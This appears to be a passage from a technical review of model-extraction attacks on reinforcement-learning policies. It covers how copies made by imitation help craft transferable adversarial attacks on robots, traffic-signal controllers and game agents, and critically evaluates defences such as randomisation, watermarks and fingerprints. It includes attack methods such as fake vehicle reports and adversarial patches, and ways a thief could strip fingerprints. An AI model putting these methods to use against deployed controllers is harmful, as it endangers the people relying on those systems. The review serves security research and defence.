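The theory no longer identifies a unique policy, because several policies can produce the same transitions. Suppose that in the two-state task, a robot can get from s1 to s2 by walking or by running. The target walks 60% of the time, runs 20% and stays 20%. A recording of states shows only that it moves 80% of the time, so a copy that runs 80% of the time and stays 20% matches it perfectly. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the copy to have the same effect on its surroundings, not necessarily to take the same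 actions. That is enough for accuracy if the reward depends only on where the robot goes, but not if running also lowers the reward by wearing out the motors.

When only one action could have caused each transition, a copier can work out the missing actions from the states. In CartPole, a push to the right raises the cart's velocity and a push to the left lowers it, so a copier who can measure all four state variables can identify every push and doesn't need recorded actions to make a faithful copy.

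### Inferring the missing actions

For less obvious cases, the copier can train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that predicts which action led from one state to the next. The copier collects training data by acting in the environment, uses the model to infer the target's actions, and then clones them. Torabi and colleagues had proposed this method earlier in 2018 as *behavioural cloning from observation*. The copier still needs access to the environment but doesn't have to train a discriminator.

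In Torabi and colleagues' comparison, the cloning method and their discriminator method both did well at balancing a double pendulum. At swinging a pendulum upright, and on Hopper and Walker2D, the cloning method did badly, while the discriminator method came close to ordinary GAIL, which was given the demonstrator's actions. Torabi and colleagues attribute the cloning method's poor results to compounding error, though errors in the inferred actions could also have contributed.

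Random disturbances also make actions harder to infer. If gusts of wind move a drone as much as its motors do, an observer can learn little from its movement about the command it received. Sun and Ma (2019), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations*, give noisy transitions as a reason to avoid inferring actions at all.

One method copies a policy from recordings in which only some actions are missing. Its discriminator takes single states as input, and a second network gives the copy a bonus in states where the target's action is known. In the table of average returns, the first column is for policies trained on the true rewards, and the last four are for this method with different shares of the actions hidden.

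| Task | True rewards | GAIL | States only | 75% hidden | 50% hidden | 25% hidden | None hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 196 | 189 | 188 | 198 | 194 | 197 | 18 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 2,400 | 2,300 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,300 |
| Humanoid | 524 | 509 | 545 | 542 | 549 | 571 | 586 |

Copies that learned from states alone did about as well as GAIL's, which agrees with what Orsini and colleagues later found in a much larger study. Surprisingly, Sun and Ma's copies often did worse when they had more actions to learn from. With every action available, their CartPole copy scored 18, no better than pushing the cart at random.

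They suspect that the demonstrations were poor, because they came from a single moment in an unstable training run. But GAIL scored 189 when it learned from complete demonstrations, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the weight on the bonus was one minus the share of hidden actions. Copies trained with more visible actions therefore also got a larger bonus for them.

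A flaw in the bonus could explain the CartPole score. The bonus is based on mutual information, so it rewards actions from which a network can predict the target's action, whether or not the two are the same. With only two actions, the network can predict the target's action as easily from a copy that always does the opposite as from one that always agrees.

The table is weak evidence about copying difficult policies. The Humanoid policy trained on true rewards scored only 524, while the target in Ho and Ermon's experiments scored 9,575. The method also assumes that the reward depends mainly on states, which is true of these four tasks but not of every task.

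Recent methods need fewer recordings. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports copies that matched the target's performance on several MuJoCo tasks after learning from one or a few episodes without actions, although the copies still had to practise in the environment. The method uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the copy's states are from the target's. Plain distances between states can be misleading, because two points on either side of a wall are close in metres but may be many steps apart. The method therefore first trains a network on a small set of random state sequences, so that its internal representation reflects how states lead to one another, and measures distances in that representation.

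The copier's robot may also have a different body from the target's. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the copier's experience to estimate which of the demonstrated transitions its robot can perform, and gives the others less influence on training. The paper also describes a second way to recover actions, in which a network learns its own labels for the changes between states and the copier matches those labels to real actions with a small amount of practice.

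### Learning from film

A single video frame shows positions but not velocities, and it may hide part of the robot. To make up for the missing velocities, Torabi and colleagues gave the policy four consecutive greyscale images and the discriminator three. Their copies did worse than the target, which had been trained on exact states, but about as well as a policy trained on the true rewards from the same kind of images. The loss therefore seems to come from information missing from the images, not from the lack of a known reward.

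A copier can usually read the sensors on their own robot, even if the target is visible only on video. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (2022) uses these readings and aims to reduce the practice needed, which had been much greater with video than with exact states. The copy acts on its own sensor readings, the discriminator compares video, and a third network learns from the copier's robot to estimate states from images.

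Measurement errors also cause problems for any method with a discriminator. For example, a shaky camera may add jitter to the target's recorded positions, while the copy's positions come exactly from a simulator. The discriminator can then separate the two by the jitter alone, and its reward gives the copy no useful guidance on how to behave. To avoid this, the copier can measure both robots with the same equipment, or add similar noise to the copy's states before passing them to the discriminator.

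### Using knowledge of how the owner trained the target

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, set a much stricter goal than GAIL's. They want a copy whose action is close to the target's in every possible state:

max_s ‖π_copy(s) − π_target(s)‖ ≤ ψ

where ψ is a tolerance that the copier chooses. Recordings alone can't guarantee this, so the attack assumes that the copier also knows the design of the target's network, and knows its reward and environment approximately.

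In the first phase of the attack, the copier works without recordings. Training by gradient ascent should end at weights where small changes no longer improve the return, so the copier tries to list all such weights. They estimate the return at points on a grid of possible weights, fit a smooth function to the slope of the return, and use a solver to find every region where the slope could be zero. If the assumptions hold, at least one candidate on the list is close to the target everywhere. In the second phase, the copier watches the target and discards any candidate whose action differs from a recorded one by more than ψ.

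| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates after the first phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Recorded state-action pairs | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left, over 25 runs | 1 to 13 | 2 to 23 |
| Average number left | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Tolerance ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Largest error of the best candidate, in one run | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The last row gives errors on states sampled across the whole state space, so the best candidates were close to the target even in states it hadn't visited during the recording. No other method in this section offers such a guarantee. But the mountain car result is loose, since actions in the standard version of that task run from −1 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.55 covers more than a quarter of that range. The copier also can't tell which of the remaining candidates is the good one. In one mountain car run, three candidates agreed with all 150 recorded actions, but one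 of them exceeded the tolerance in other states.

The method can't scale to ordinary policies in this form. The pendulum network had 11 weights, so a grid with two values for each has 2,048 points. For Ho and Ermon's CartPole network, which has roughly 10,800 weights, the number of points would have more than 3,000 digits. The guarantee also assumes that training ran until it reached a maximum, but owners often stop earlier.

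Sajid and colleagues allow for randomness in how the system responds to actions and for errors in what the copier knows about the training objective, but not for errors in the recordings. Because a single mismatch is enough to discard a candidate, such errors could easily eliminate the right one. If 1% of recorded actions were wrong by more than the tolerance, a perfect candidate would have only a 22% chance of passing all 150 comparisons. A copier with imperfect sensors would have to tolerate some mismatches, and would probably need more recordings to narrow down the candidates as much.

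## Attacking the original through its copy

An attacker who watches a policy act can see which action it takes in each state. With a copy's weights, the attacker can also calculate how the copy's action would change if the state were slightly different, search for inputs that mislead the copy, and then try them on the original.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to change a network's output. A standard quick method, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever makes the network's original choice less likely. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient that gives these directions. *Transfer* occurs when an example made on one network, the *source*, also misleads another.

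Even a poor copy can be a useful source of adversarial examples when the policy has many inputs. Suppose a policy multiplies each input by +1 or −1, adds up the results, and pushes right if the total is positive. With n inputs, FGSM shifts the total by nε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift it by only √n · ε. An 84-by-84 colour image contains 21,168 numbers, so FGSM has about 145 times the effect of random noise. If a copy has the right sign for only 55% of the inputs, its examples still have a tenth of the full effect on the original, which is about 15 times the effect of noise. CartPole has only four inputs, so even an attack with every sign right has only twice the effect of noise, and experiments on it especially need a random-noise control.

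A copy can also match every recorded action and still produce attacks that don't transfer to the original. Suppose the original pushes right when x1 + x2 is positive, and x1 and x2 happen to be equal in every recorded state. A copy that pushes right when 3·x1 − x2 is positive agrees with the original in all of them. To make the copy push right, FGSM raises x1 and lowers x2 by the same amount, but these changes cancel in the original's sum.

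### Transfer without copying

An attacker can also train their own policy on the same task, so a copy is useful only if it produces more effective adversarial examples than that policy does. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) measured how well adversarial examples transfer between separately trained policies on video games. The examples worked best when the attacker had the target's own weights, less well when they came from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least well when the algorithm was different. Even then, they significantly reduced the target's performance in most games, especially at larger values of ε.

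Other early attackers had some contact with the target. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) trained a replica on a DQN target's training observations, then used the replica to steer the target towards actions the attacker had chosen. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who can only eavesdrop on the target's actions and rewards and can't use its environment. Attacks built using policies trained on related tasks still did severe damage.

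However, attacks built on a copy don't always transfer well to the original. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that FGSM became much weaker when the attacker had to use a substitute policy, particularly on the simulated control tasks Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker. It attributes the drop to adversarial examples that overfit the substitute.

### Behzadan and Hsu's copies

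Behzadan and Hsu trained CartPole policies with DQN, A2C and PPO. They copied each one from 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 observations using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, which also needs the rewards. In each state, they used FGSM to search for an adversarial example against the copy and presented any they found to the original. A transfer succeeded if the original changed its action. The table gives the average number of successful transfers per 500-step episode.

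| Target | 5,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO | 174 | 113 | 75 |

With 5,000 observations, the attack changed about a third of each target's decisions. It changed a smaller share when there were fewer observations, which is evidence that copying itself helped, since the copying method stayed the same. With 5,000 observations, attacks transferred as well from copies of the PPO policy as from copies of the DQN policy, even though the PPO copies came from a Q-learning method. The training algorithms therefore did not need to match closely here.

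The size of the effect is harder to judge because Behzadan and Hsu didn't test random noise. A well-balanced CartPole policy often switches between left and right, so a small change in any direction may alter its choice. They also don't report how many examples misled the copy. The poorer copies may have produced fewer such examples, or examples that transferred less often. The table also counts changed actions, which don't necessarily make the pole fall.

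In a second experiment, Behzadan and Hsu trained another agent to decide when to interfere with the target, using the copy's value estimates to pick the worst action. With 6 to 11 interferences per episode, the targets lost between 478 and 491 of a possible 500 points. But Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every interference would succeed, so this experiment didn't test transfer. It also provides little evidence that the copy was useful. A loss of 491 points means the episode lasted about nine steps, and pushing an upright CartPole the same way at every step makes it fall about that quickly.

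### What the Pong experiment compared

Chen and colleagues tested how well adversarial examples transfer on Pong, with targets from five algorithm families. They used FGSM to make 1,000 adversarial examples on each source policy, measured how often these misled the target, and averaged the results over three repetitions. Success rates were higher when the source and target came from the same family, and generally lower for PPO targets than for others. They conclude that their extraction attack makes adversarial attacks much more effective.

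That conclusion depends on whether the matching sources were GAIL copies of the targets, which the paper leaves unclear. It calls the sources "shadow" models, meaning separately trained ones, when it explains how the examples were made, but refers to an "extracted" model in the results. It reports GAIL copying only on CartPole. It attributes the Pong result to similar gradients among policies from the same family, an explanation that would apply equally to a separately trained policy.

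Even if the matching sources were GAIL copies, the experiment compared them with policies from other families, so it couldn't separate the effect of copying from the effect of using the target's algorithm. At most, it shows that knowing the target's family helps. An attacker who has learned the family from the algorithm classifier already has 50 shadow models of that family and could use one of them without running GAIL.

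A direct test would compare attacks built on a GAIL copy, attacks built on a separately trained policy from the same family, and random noise of the same size. No such test appears to have been published. The noise should change every input by the full permitted amount, ε, as FGSM does, because uniform noise between −ε and ε changes each input by only half of ε on average. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes full-size noise and points out that most earlier work used only uniform or normal noise.

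### Policies that imitate the same task

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) studied how attacks transfer between policies trained with five types of behavioural cloning on simulated robot-arm tasks. The policies all learned from human demonstrations, so the sources weren't copies of the targets. But because they imitated people doing the same tasks, they are closer to a copy and its original than two policies trained on rewards would be.

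For each source, they computed one fixed pattern to add to every camera image. The table shows how often four of the target types still succeeded at moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). It leaves out implicit behavioural cloning, which almost never succeeded at these tasks even without an attack. The last column uses whichever other algorithm gave the strongest attack.

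| Task | Target | Random noise | Same algorithm, trained separately | Strongest other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Ordinary cloning | 72% | 2% | 1% |
| Can | Cloning with memory (LSTM-GMM) | 83% | 48% | 11% |
| Can | Diffusion Policy | 99% | 0% | 31% |
| Can | VQ-BET, a transformer | 93% | 30% | 50% |
| Square | Ordinary cloning | 64% | 7% | 4% |
| Square | Cloning with memory (LSTM-GMM) | 41% | 0% | 0% |
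| Square | Diffusion Policy | 96% | 12% | 87% |
| Square | VQ-BET, a transformer | 68% | 10% | 22% |

Using the target's own algorithm for the source mattered a great deal for attacking Diffusion Policy on Square, but hardly at all for attacking ordinary cloning. Among sources that used a different algorithm from the target, Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, was the strongest against every other target in the table. An attacker who doesn't know the target's algorithm could therefore do well by always using Diffusion Policy as the source.

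Transfer was weak on the easiest task, lifting a cube. Three of the five target types either kept success rates of at least 97% whichever source the attack came from, or stayed close to their rate under random noise. Kalra and colleagues report that the strongest transfer on this task reduced success by 88%, but this was against the cloning method with memory, which is unusually sensitive to noise. Random noise alone cut its success rate from 95% to 41%, and the strongest transferred pattern cut it to 11%.

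### Attacks prepared from recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tests an attacker who has only 20 recorded episodes of the target and never queries it while preparing the attack. The attacker can practise in a matching environment and see task rewards there. During the attack, they read the target's observations and alter them within a fixed bound to try to make the target break safety rules such as a speed limit.

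In simulation, the damage was sometimes severe. On CarRun, where a car has to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, the average number of steps with a violation rose from 0.1 to 257 out of 300 at the largest permitted change. The attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and permitted change. On DroneRun, however, it caused 66 steps with violations per episode at a medium permitted change, while uniform noise caused 129 in a separate test. In a driving simulator, the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 12 while the return fell only from 257 to 247, so an owner who monitored only the return could miss the attack.

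The recordings didn't have to come from the target. In tests on 11 pairs of independently trained policies, the median attack did 1.03 times as much damage with recordings of the other policy as with recordings of the target. The attacker's stand-in policy also learns from task rewards and inferred safety limits and isn't trained to match the target's actions. The results therefore show that recordings of safe behaviour on a task can help an attacker, but not that a faithful copy is necessary.

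### When a better copy hardly helps

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, compared a good copy with a poor one. Their target is a PPO policy that controls the traffic lights in a simulation of a real intersection in Cologne. The policy relies on reports of how many vehicles are waiting, and the attacker can add fake vehicles to the reports from one of the intersection's four approaches.

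The copies were made by behavioural cloning. A copy given reports from all four approaches predicted 99% of the target's choices, while one given reports from only the attacker's approach predicted 79%. The table gives the average waiting time at the intersection, which was 5.3 seconds without an attack.

| Attack | Up to 10 fictitious vehicles per lane | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the 99% copy | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
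| Using the 79% copy | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always reporting the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Adding a random number | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

Always reporting the maximum did as much damage as either copy-based attack. The attacker can only increase two numbers, the queue lengths in the two lanes, so gradients add little useful information. Even the target's own gradients gave almost no advantage under the same restrictions, with an average wait of 17.0 seconds compared with 16.4 for the 79% copy in a separate test. Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the reporting system. The copy remains useful for choosing between causing general delay and gaining green time, and for attacking without altering every report.

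Attackers may not need a copy for robots built on public models either. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed printed patterns to go under an object that a robot must handle. They optimised the patterns on one robot policy and tested them in simulation on four others, without using any information about those four. The policies' average success rates fell from 93–99% to 24–50%, compared with 76–92% for a random pattern.

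Attacks may transfer even better when the source model is closely related to the target. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a pattern made on the public model OpenVLA-7B reduced the success rate of a related fine-tuned model from 98.25% to 5.75% in simulation. When Liu and colleagues adapted that method to a different kind of source model, a target related to OpenVLA still succeeded 66% of the time. The two tests placed the patterns differently, so the choice of source model may explain only part of the difference in success rates.

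### Evidence from real machines

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports the clearest physical test, an attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 5 runs with random noise of the same maximum size and none of the 20 runs without interference.

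The same experiment suggests how much a better copy could help, because a perfect copy would have the target's own gradients. Using those gradients raised the average share of steps that were unsafe or lost after the robot left the track from 65% to 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. For a simpler attack, designed only to make the robot's actions as different as possible from normal, the share rose from 35% to 84%. A better copy may therefore be most useful to an attacker who doesn't know which actions would be dangerous.

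This attacker altered the numbers that the robot's software had extracted from its camera and motion sensors, which would require breaking into that software first. Printed patterns work without a break-in, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs also disrupted a real robot, but they give no success rates for those trials in the main paper.

An opponent in a game can influence what the target sees by moving, without tampering with the target's inputs. Bui and colleagues used their GAIL-based imitation to train such an opponent in simulation.

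## Making copying harder and proving that it happened

The owner of a policy can try to make it harder to copy, or prepare a way to recognise copies. Someone using GAIL records the target doing its ordinary work and trains the copy elsewhere, so a defence has to change what those recordings contain or add something to them that the copy will also learn.

### Random choices among good actions

In their paper on imitation attacks, Behzadan and Hsu propose a defence called *constrained randomisation of policy*. In each state, the target estimates how much return it would lose by taking each action instead of the best one. It then chooses at random among the best action and any others whose loss is below a limit, Ω_max. A higher limit makes the target less predictable but lowers its return.

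The two-state task gives a reward of 1 for each step in s2. A target in s1 earns 9 if it moves at once and 8.1 if it stays for one step first, so staying loses 0.9. With a limit of 1, the target would move only half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 8.18.

The inequality in the printed algorithm appears to be reversed. It admits an action if the loss is at least Ω_max, so the target would choose between the best action and the most harmful ones. The paper's text describes the opposite. It also describes a limit on the total loss, whereas the algorithm checks each action separately. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 1 per action allows a total loss of up to 100.

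Behzadan and Hsu didn't test the idea. Chen and colleagues also suggest making the target more random, but leave testing to future work. Randomness would probably force a copier to collect more recordings, since Foster and colleagues' guarantees for cloning improve more slowly with data when the target is random. But a perfect copy of the randomised policy has the same return as the target (8.18 in the example), so randomising lowers the owner's return as much as the copier's.

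The limit on losses also helps the copier. When the pole is about to fall, only one push can save it, so the target makes that push every time and a few recordings are enough to learn it. The randomness affects only decisions that hardly matter to the return, so it hinders someone who wants a faithful copy more than someone who wants a copy that performs well.

### Switching between two policies

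Zhan and colleagues tried to make the recordings misleading instead of noisy. In their method, the owner trains two policies for the same task and picks one at random for each episode. A copier who doesn't know which policy produced which episode pools the recordings, so the clone mixes the two policies' actions in every state. Training maximises

(average return of the pair) − β · (return of the clone)

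where β sets how much weight the owner gives to harming the clone. To estimate the second term, the owner simulates a clone that chooses between the two policies afresh at every step.

The method was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal in the corner. The best possible policy has an average return of −9. Each clone learned from a million recorded steps.

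| Pair of policies | Return of the pair | Return of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hinder cloning | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Trained normally, stopped at a similar return | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Trained normally, stopped very early | −44.59 | −44.52 |

The clone of the hindering pair took 2.7 times as many steps as the pair did. The paper's headline figure, a fivefold loss, compares the clone with the best possible policy. The owner also lost a lot of performance, because the pair took 1.8 times as many steps as the best policy.

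The clone's poor result is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Syed and colleagues, which implies that a perfect clone of the pooled recordings has the same return as the pair. For example, a corridor has nine squares and an exit beyond each end, and episodes start in a random square. One policy always walks left and the other always walks right, so each takes five steps on average. A perfect clone of the pair walks left with probability 0.9 in the leftmost square, 0.5 in the middle and 0.1 in the rightmost. It sometimes turns back, but it also tends to take the nearer exit, so it too takes exactly five steps on average. The two normally trained pairs in the table follow the same pattern.

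The argument holds only if recorded episodes continue until the task is finished, but Zhan and colleagues stop theirs after 100 steps. The policies in the pair they illustrate learned to stay put if they started in either of two squares beside the goal. A clone that learns to wait there can get stuck on its way to the goal.

Their method of measuring returns may then exaggerate the harm. They calculated the expected number of steps to the goal from each square and capped it at 100. Suppose a clone has a 10% chance of getting stuck permanently and otherwise arrives in 10 steps. It would average 19 steps in real episodes limited to 100 steps, but its expected time without a limit is infinite, so their method would record it as 100.

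The experiment also covers only behavioural cloning. Zhan and colleagues leave out adversarial imitation because running a copy in the environment may be costly. A GAIL copy that matched the pair's occupancy measure would also match their return, even if the copier never worked out which of the two policies produced each episode.

A copier who can work that out has an easier task. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues trained the pair against an observer that remembered the episode so far. The resulting policies were either good or useless, and in both cases the clone did about as well as the pair. They conclude that an observer with a powerful enough model should be able to imitate any policy.

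### Abnormal queries and unusual use

A policy that answers queries may receive inputs that never occur in normal use. Zhuang and colleagues' query attack depends on such inputs because it starts without knowing the range of each input. They found that the owner could greatly weaken the attack by having the policy answer out-of-range inputs with random actions. The attack searches for inputs where a clone makes large errors. No clone can predict random actions, so the random actions probably draw the search away from the target's usual states.

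This defence has no drawback in normal operation, although a robot with a faulty sensor might also start acting at random. It has no effect on a copier who records only valid states.

Other defences, designed for classifiers, reduce the information in each answer. The owner can make the model's probabilities less precise or return only the top choice. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop their attack, because the copier needs only the chosen action.

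They also suggest looking for patterns of use that distinguish a copier from an ordinary customer. This could work against Zhuang and colleagues' attack, which needs millions of queries, but Ho and Ermon's GAIL copy of a Hopper policy needed only four episodes, which would last 80 seconds in total at 50 steps per second. These are ordinary episodes, and the copier does all the practice on their own equipment. If the target is a robot working in public, the owner may not know that someone is recording it.

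Chen and colleagues also propose training policies with new, secret algorithms. This would help only if a copier had to use the same algorithm as the target, and there is only weak evidence that it must. A secret algorithm that trains an ordinary network still produces a policy that another network of the same design can represent.

An owner with a private simulator is probably better off not releasing it, because GAIL trains the copy by running it in an environment. Without the simulator, the copier would have to build a substitute or use behavioural cloning, which usually needs more recordings.

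### Watermarks in states that never occur

A *watermark* is a distinctive behaviour that the owner trains into a policy in order to recognise copies of it. *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) puts the watermark in states that CartPole can't produce.

The policy learns CartPole together with a small second task that has the same kinds of inputs and actions. The second task has four main states, in which the cart is 5 units to the left or right of the centre and the pole leans 25 degrees to the left or right, just outside CartPole's limits of 4.8 units and 24 degrees. The correct pushes in these states are right, left, right, left. Each correct push gives a reward of 1 and leads to the next state in a loop, while a wrong push gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. During training, the policy plays one episode of this task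 for every ten of CartPole.

The owner checks a suspect policy by running it in the second task. The marked DQN policy scored the maximum of 500 on both tasks. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 on CartPole but averaged 1.4 to 2.8 on the second task.

A score of 500 is less conclusive than it seems because a DQN policy is deterministic, so the 500 correct pushes are the same four repeated 125 times. If an unmarked policy's choices in those four states were arbitrary, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right. A loop of 20 states would cut that chance to about one in a million, but training would take longer.

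Behzadan and Hsu designed the mark to expose someone who steals the weights directly, but that thief could still hide it. The marked states are impossible in CartPole, so the thief could add a filter that returns random actions for impossible inputs. The same filter protects a policy from query attacks, and it wouldn't affect how well the policy balances the pole.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the mark survives their GAIL-based attack. They built it into CartPole policies trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, three for each algorithm, and then copied the policies. The copies balanced the pole as well as the originals but didn't follow the marked sequence.

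Chen and colleagues describe this as removing the watermark, but the copies never acquired it. The marked states don't occur in recordings of normal play, so the copier's data doesn't show what the original does there. Cloning from the same recordings would have the same result, and the copier doesn't need to know that the policy has a watermark.

In the same experiment, the marked PPO and A2C policies scored lower on the second task than the marked DQN policies, because they sample their actions and a single wrong push ends the episode. A policy that gives the correct push a probability of 99% would complete 200 steps only 13% of the time. To recognise its own policy reliably, an owner would have to allow some errors or run the suspect policy without randomness.

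### Watermarks in ordinary behaviour

A copy can inherit a mark only if the mark appears in the recordings. *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) took a step towards this by using states from the policy's normal environment. According to *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023), the marked actions do no damage in these states, and the owner changes the rewards during training so that the policy learns them. A verifier then compares the suspect's action probabilities in those states with the original's.

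The temporal watermark reportedly survives modifications such as compression and fine-tuning (training the stolen policy a little further). Both modifications start from the stolen weights, whereas imitation trains a new policy from recordings of behaviour, so this robustness doesn't show that an imitated copy would inherit the watermark.

Whether a GAIL copy would pick up the mark depends partly on how often the marked states come up. If the target spends 0.1% of its time in them, a copy that acted completely differently there would add at most 0.0007 to the Jensen-Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises. The discriminator could easily miss a difference that small. Behavioural cloning might pick up the mark more readily, because it trains directly on every recorded action. Making the marked states more common would help the owner, but it would also give the copier more chances to notice the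 odd behaviour.

Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, hid a mark in a robot's movements so that an owner could detect it on video. Their method, CoNoCo, is for policies that calculate an average action and add random noise to it:

action = average action + scale × noise

The owner replaces the usual noise with a sequence generated from a secret seed. A filter concentrates this noise in a secret band of frequencies. Rescaling then keeps the distribution at any single step the same, so only the relation between the noise at different steps changes.

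To look for the mark, the owner regenerates the sequence from the seed and stretches it to fit the video's frame rate, trying a range of speeds because the robot's exact control rate may be unknown. The owner then calculates the *coherency* between the sequence and the robot's movement, which is like a correlation at each frequency, with a magnitude from 0 to 1.

Coherency is useful here because the robot's mechanics don't reduce it, provided they respond to commands linearly and in a way that doesn't change over time. The owner can therefore add the noise to motor torques and look for it in velocities estimated from video. Other movement does reduce coherency, to 0.71 if the added noise is as strong as everything else in its frequency band, and to 0.30 if it is a tenth as strong, so the owner should choose a band in which the robot normally moves little.

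Amir and colleagues report strong detection of the mark in simulation and on real robots, using motion capture and video from the side and from above. The mark also remained detectable under several kinds of interference, including noise added to hide it.

A GAIL copy probably wouldn't inherit this mark, although every recording contains it. The copy learns the average action and the size of the noise, then generates its own noise, unrelated to the secret sequence. A discriminator that receives single state-action pairs would have little chance of picking up the mark, since the mark is a relation between steps. A discriminator that receives longer stretches might train the copy to jitter at the right frequencies, but the detector looks for one particular sequence. Someone who stole the weights could also remove the mark by running the policy with different noise or none.

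### Fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a distinctive feature that a policy already has, so the owner doesn't need to change how the policy is trained. Tekgul and Asokan use adversarial masks as fingerprints. These are fixed patterns that, when added to the policy's input images, make it choose wrong actions.

The owner searches for masks that mislead the original policy but don't have the same effect on five policies trained separately with the same algorithm. To test a suspect, an independent judge adds each of up to ten masks to the suspect's inputs for 40 consecutive steps and compares the suspect's actions with the original's on the same masked images. A mask counts as a vote for "stolen" if the actions match at least half the time, and the majority decides.

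Tekgul and Asokan tested the method on DQN, A2C and PPO policies for the games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Exact copies agreed with the originals almost all the time, and no separately trained policy received a majority of "stolen" votes. However, the five separately trained policies that shared the original's algorithm were the ones the owner had used to choose the masks. The other ten used different algorithms, to which adversarial patterns transfer less well anyway. The test therefore didn't include the most important innocent party, a rival who had used the same algorithm to train a policy the owner had never seen.

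They then modified stolen policies to see whether the fingerprints survived. The table shows performance loss as a share of the gap between the stolen policy's return and the worst possible return.

| Stolen policy | Modification | Agreement under masks | "Stolen" votes | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | Fine-tuning, 200 episodes | 94% | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| Pong, DQN | Fine-tuning, 200 episodes | 90% | 9 of 10 | 0% |
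| Pong, PPO | Fine-tuning, 200 episodes | 88% | 9 of 10 | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | Fine-tuning, 200 episodes | 62% | 6 of 10 | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | Fine-tuning, 200 episodes | 16% | 2 of 10 | 87% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Fine-tuning, 200 episodes | 25% | 3 of 10 | 51% |
| Pong, A2C | Removing 75% of connections, then fine-tuning | 67% | 6 of 10 | 0% |
| Pong, DQN | Adversarial training | 4% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

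Tekgul and Asokan count the two failures after fine-tuning as successes for the defence, because the thief ruined the policy while removing the fingerprint. But the thief may have chosen bad settings. Even 50 episodes of fine-tuning reduced the performance of the DQN policy for Ms. Pac-Man by 79%, although the thief had cut the learning rate by a factor of 100. More skilful fine-tuning might have removed the fingerprint and kept the policy working.

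Adversarial training, which makes a policy resist small changes to its inputs, removed the fingerprint from the Pong DQN policy without hurting its performance. When the owner had already trained the original policy this way, further adversarial training didn't remove the fingerprint, and agreement stayed at 84–89%.

An ownership test also has to resist false claims. Tekgul and Asokan simulated a dishonest accuser who chose masks without checking whether they also misled other people's policies. At normal mask strength, the false claim failed against five of the six victims. It succeeded against the PPO policy for Pong, which agreed with the accuser's policy 56% of the time. Tekgul and Asokan recommend that the judge limit mask strength and test the masks on other, separately trained policies. Owners could also register their policies and fingerprints in advance, with a date.

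All these tests start from stolen weights, and the paper leaves imitation outside its scope. Tekgul and Asokan tried the extraction attack of Chen and colleagues but couldn't obtain good copies. They suspect the attack had worked on CartPole because that task was simpler. They mention this only briefly and report no results, but it adds to the doubt about whether the attack works on harder tasks.

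They think fingerprints might survive extraction because Chen and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between policies from the same algorithm family. That finding offers little support, since the owner deliberately chooses masks that don't transfer between separately trained policies in the same family. A GAIL copy starts from new weights and can match every recorded action but still respond differently to altered inputs (see the previous section).

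A copier who wants to attack the target may still have trouble avoiding the fingerprint, because a copy that shares more of the target's weaknesses is more useful for preparing attacks but also more likely to carry the fingerprint. A copier who only wants a policy that performs well does not need those weaknesses and can use adversarial training to remove them.

### Resemblance as evidence

A faithful copy may be recognisable without any mark. To argue that a suspect policy is a copy, an owner could use a comparison like the fidelity test of Chen and colleagues, in which GAIL copies resembled their targets much more closely than separately trained policies did.

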